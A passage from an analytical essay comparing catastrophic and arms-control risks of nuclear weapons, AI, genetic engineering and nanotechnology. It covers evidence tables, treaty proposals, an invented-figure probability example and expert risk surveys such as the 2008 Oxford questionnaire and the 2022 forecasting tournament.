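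| Arms races | Tens of thousands of warheads (shown) | Major powers compete to adopt it (shown) | Fear of falling behind drove the Soviet programme (shown) | Likely in most military uses (argued) |
| Crisis stability | Depends on whether forces can survive an attack (argued) | Less time to decide, and doubts about command systems (argued) | Too slow to prevent a nuclear launch (argued) | Hidden robots could strike first (argued) |
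| People and society outside war | Fallout from tests (shown) | Makes cyberattacks cheaper (shown) | Engineered germs could escape or reach criminals (argued) | Particles may harm health, and criminals could use tiny weapons (argued) |
| Speed of change | Slow (shown) | Very fast (shown) | Fast since CRISPR (shown) | Gradual so far, with no date for assemblers (unknown) |
| Capable actors | Nine states (shown) | Few can train leading models, many can use them (shown) | Thousands of laboratories, but nobody knows how many could make a weapon (unknown) | Many for ordinary products, none for assemblers (shown) |
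| Attack or defence | Attack, since a few warheads are enough (argued) | Helps both (unknown) | Attack, until a vaccine is ready (argued) | No clear answer (unknown) |
| Verification | Works when inspectors have access (shown) | Chips are countable, but their use is hidden (argued) | Hard even with wide access (shown) | No common object to count (argued) |

Nuclear weapons have seven judgements marked as shown, genetic engineering five, AI four and nanotechnology one. These totals measure the amount of evidence, not the degree of danger, and evidence has had more time to accumulate for older technologies. Genetic engineering has a higher total than AI partly because the Soviet programme left records.

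Taken together, the rows on speed, actors and verification show that nuclear weapons change slowly, belong to nine states and are open to inspection. None of the newer technologies has all three advantages, and AI and genetic engineering have none of them, unless limits on chips can keep the most powerful AI models in a few hands. People who apply lessons from nuclear history to AI, whether hopeful or pessimistic, are therefore reasoning from an unusually favourable case for arms control.

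### Three tests for a set

A table with shared rows does not prove that its columns belong together, since anyone could add a column for poison gas. Two technologies deserve a joint assessment if they pass at least one of three tests:

1. They have a common cause, so that progress in both tends to come at the same time.
2. They have a combined route to harm, meaning that someone could use both together to do damage that neither would allow alone.
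3. They have a shared remedy, so that one measure would reduce the danger from both.

| Pair | Common cause | Combined route to harm | Shared remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and genetic engineering | Strong | Plausible | Partial |
| AI and nanotechnology | Strong for chips | Plausible for small robots | Partial |
| Genetic engineering and nanotechnology | Partial | Plausible for targeted agents | Strong |
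| AI and nuclear weapons | Weak | Plausible | Partial |

AI already speeds up parts of biology, so a burst of progress in AI would probably bring one in genetic engineering. The combined danger is a germ that AI helps to design or produce, though the evidence for it is mixed, as the 2025 trial with novices showed. An AI company can stop its models from giving dangerous advice, and a DNA supplier can refuse suspicious orders. An attacker who needed both the advice and the DNA would have to get past both safeguards, but neither would stop a determined government.

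Nanotechnology mostly drives AI rather than the reverse, because AI depends on chips with nanoscale parts. The most concrete combined danger is a very small armed robot, which needs both miniature parts and AI that can find its target. In 2005 Altmann proposed a general ban on mobile machines smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres, with very few exceptions. Such a ban would restrain both technologies, but it would be much harder to agree on today because it would also cover many of the small drones that people now use for photography and farming.

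Altmann (2013) lists biotechnology, AI and nanotechnology among the "converging technologies", and the label fits genetic engineering and nanotechnology best. Both work with structures the size of large molecules, and their researchers share methods and instruments. The danger in combining them is a particle that carries a toxin or gene to a chosen organ. The 2007 mouse experiment used a medical version of such a particle. This pair has the best shared remedy, because the conventions on chemical and biological weapons already forbid such an agent, whatever its makers call it. However, the biological convention still has no verification system.

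AI is also linked to nuclear weapons, which a study of only the three newer technologies would miss. The common cause is weak, because progress in AI does not bring progress in warheads. But AI could interfere with warning systems or rush the people who decide on a launch, and the result could be worse than almost anything else in the table. A rule that keeps humans in control of nuclear launches would address that danger without regulating biology or nanotechnology.

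The three newer technologies are linked in pairs, but "nanotechnology" means different things in different links. It means chips in the link with AI's computing power, robots in the link with AI on the battlefield, and particles in the link with biology. A ban on the particles would not restrict the robots. The two pairs that include nanotechnology therefore give less support for treating the three technologies as a single set than the table suggests.

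### One treaty or several

Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* proposes a single binding treaty to cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. Its main principle would be precaution, or acting against a grave danger before there is proof. A body of experts would make decisions under the treaty, which would also regulate scientists, protect laboratories and oversee the publication of dangerous results.

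Wilson's best argument is about who should judge the risk. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth, and opponents went to court to try to stop it before it started running. Judges struggled with the science, and the scientists who could assess the danger had an interest in running the machine. AI companies that test their own models have the same conflict of interest, and so may biologists who work with dangerous germs. An independent body could help assess the risks in both fields.

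It is less clear that the same rules could cover all three technologies. Wilson judged that only bioengineering posed an immediate global risk, and he had in mind then-recent experiments that had made bird flu spread among ferrets. He thought the risks from AI and nanotechnology lay in the future. His judgement about AI has not held up, which shows how quickly a treaty's priorities could become outdated. Altmann, by contrast, proposed limits in seven areas for nanotechnology alone, from sensors to space weapons.

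The proposals could be combined if states set up one expert body and then negotiated separate rules for each technology. The body could notice links between the technologies that specialists miss, and a deadlock over one technology would not block rules for the others. The body would still have no power over a major state that refused to join.

### What a joint assessment adds to the arithmetic

An example with invented figures shows what analysts would miss if they studied each technology alone. Suppose that AI makes a major advance in 20 percent of years. In those years, a biological shock, such as a new kind of germ weapon, has a 5 percent chance of occurring, and a nanotechnology shock has a 1 percent chance. In other years, the chances are 1 percent and 0.1 percent. Apart from their shared link to AI, the two shocks are unrelated within any one year.

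The chance of at least one shock is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or 5.95 percent, in a year with an AI advance. In any other year it is 1 − 0.99 × 0.999, or about 1.1 percent. The average over all years is

0.2 × 5.95% + 0.8 × 1.1% ≈ 2.07%.

Now suppose that two separate teams study the shocks and never consider AI. One finds that biological shocks happen in 1.8 percent of years, and the other finds that nanotechnology shocks happen in 0.28 percent. Both are correct. If someone combines their results as though the shocks were independent, the answers differ from the true ones in some respects only:

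| | Linked through AI | Treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| At least one shock in a year | 2.07% | 2.07% |
| Both shocks in the same year | 0.0108% | 0.0050% |
| Share of the risk in years with an AI advance | 58% | 20% |

The separate teams get the total almost right. They underestimate the chance of a double shock by half, but the error may not matter because a double shock happens only about once in 9,300 years. A year with both shocks would have to be about 190 times as harmful as a year with one for double shocks to make up half of the expected harm. Someone who argues from overlapping crises therefore has to show that two shocks together would do far more harm than the same two shocks separately. That could be true if the second arrived while governments were already close to war.

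The larger error is about timing. If governments could halve the risk in years with an AI advance, for instance by stepping up the screening of DNA orders and opening extra communication channels between rivals, they would cut the total risk by 29 percent. The same effort in as many randomly chosen years would cut it by only 10 percent. But governments would have to recognise a major advance soon enough to act, and they might not if a company kept it secret.

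The result depends on the assumption that AI makes shocks more likely. If an AI advance instead brought better vaccines and halved the biological risk, that risk would be lowest in the years with an advance. The example also assumes that an advance affects risk for only one year, whereas a published model or method stays in use. If the effects lasted longer, the risk would be less concentrated in particular years, and special precautions in those years would be less useful.

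### What experts have estimated

Nobody can measure such probabilities directly, so people have asked experts to guess. In July 2008, participants at a conference in Oxford filled in an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers, some of which were:

| Cause of death before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
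|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| The largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| All wars of any kind | 98% | 30% | 4% |

The respondents rated nanotechnology weapons, which did not exist, as likely as AI to cause extinction and much more likely than nuclear war. Their answers were also hard to reconcile. They thought nanotechnology weapons more likely to kill everyone than all wars combined, although most such weapons would presumably be used in a war. People often give a higher figure to a vivid particular danger than to the general category that contains it, and the conference had included a talk on molecular manufacturing. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results cautiously. They had left out blank answers, and if some of those meant zero, omitting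 them would have pushed the medians up.

Seven years later Pamlin and Armstrong collected existing estimates for twelve global risks over the next hundred years. They put the chance that nanotechnology would permanently end civilisation or human life at 0.01 percent, 500 times lower than the 2008 figure for extinction by nanotechnology weapons alone. For AI they gave a range from 0 to 10 percent, which is too wide to be very informative. They called their numbers placeholders. Armstrong worked at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom, and no discovery between 2008 and 2015 could explain a 500-fold change, so the difference mostly reflects how people arrived at the numbers.

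Such figures can also change as writers repeat them. Wilson, citing a magazine's review of a book by the astronomer Martin Rees, reports that Rees saw a 50 percent chance of human extinction before the 22nd century. Rees had actually given present civilisation even odds of surviving, which is a much less extreme claim.

The most careful attempt so far is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading each other. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' median was 4 percent for nuclear weapons, about 2 percent for AI and 0.8 percent for engineered germs. AI specialists put the risk from AI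 at 12 percent.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the two groups were supposed to converge on good predictions by talking to each other, but mostly did not. After four months, their predictions about AI still differed almost sixfold. Because the organisers feared spreading dangerous ideas, they kept the question about engineered germs out of the main tournament and asked it in a separate survey. Those answers had less of the debate that was meant to improve them.

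The forecasts are also old. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well, which gives no reason to prefer one group's view of 2100 to the other's. Both groups had given less than a 10 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. Their underestimate of AI's abilities weakens any argument that relies on their low figures for its dangers, although it does not prove that those figures were too low.

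A more basic problem for a debate about peace is that all these estimates count deaths. They would leave out a government that used AI to force its rivals to surrender without a fight, even though this would destroy the existing peace. They would include an engineered plague that killed a tenth of humanity, even if every peace agreement held. The published medians also cover each danger separately, with no estimate of how often two would occur together, so they can't replace the invented figures in the example above.

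### The same assessment without nanotechnology

Leaving out nanotechnology raises the share of the table's judgements about newer technologies that count as shown from 10 of 27 to 9 of 18. Little is lost, because the pair with the strongest case for joint study, AI and genetic engineering, remains.

In the invented example, the yearly chance of a shock falls from 2.07 to 1.8 percent, and 56 percent of the risk still comes in years with an AI advance. A double shock is no longer possible because only one kind of shock is left. The more common overlap, between a major AI advance and a biological shock, would still occur in 1 percent of years, compared with 0.36 percent if the two were unrelated. Most of what the joint assessment adds therefore comes from the link between AI and biology.

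How much expert risk estimates would change if nanotechnology were left out depends on their date. In 2008 nanotechnology weapons tied for first place among the causes of extinction, so leaving them out would have changed the results greatly. The main risk questions in the 2022 tournament covered nuclear weapons, disease and AI, but did not treat nanotechnology separately. Rickli and Vllasi (2025), in *The Weaponization of Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on Global Risk*, chose AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. They argue that governments should look beyond threats from particular states, because other groups are gaining access to these technologies too. Their choice suggests that AI and biology remain on such lists while the choice of a third technology depends partly on fashion.

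Other assessments could cover existing nanotechnology, with chips and small robots included under AI, and particles that deliver poisons or germs under chemical and biological weapons. Only molecular manufacturing would not fit into either. It also has the least evidence behind it and, if Gubrud is right about self-copying machines, would give the shortest warning. Since nobody has built a working assembler, a small group of scientists could watch for the first one and reopen the question if it appeared. This would take far less effort than negotiating a treaty in advance.
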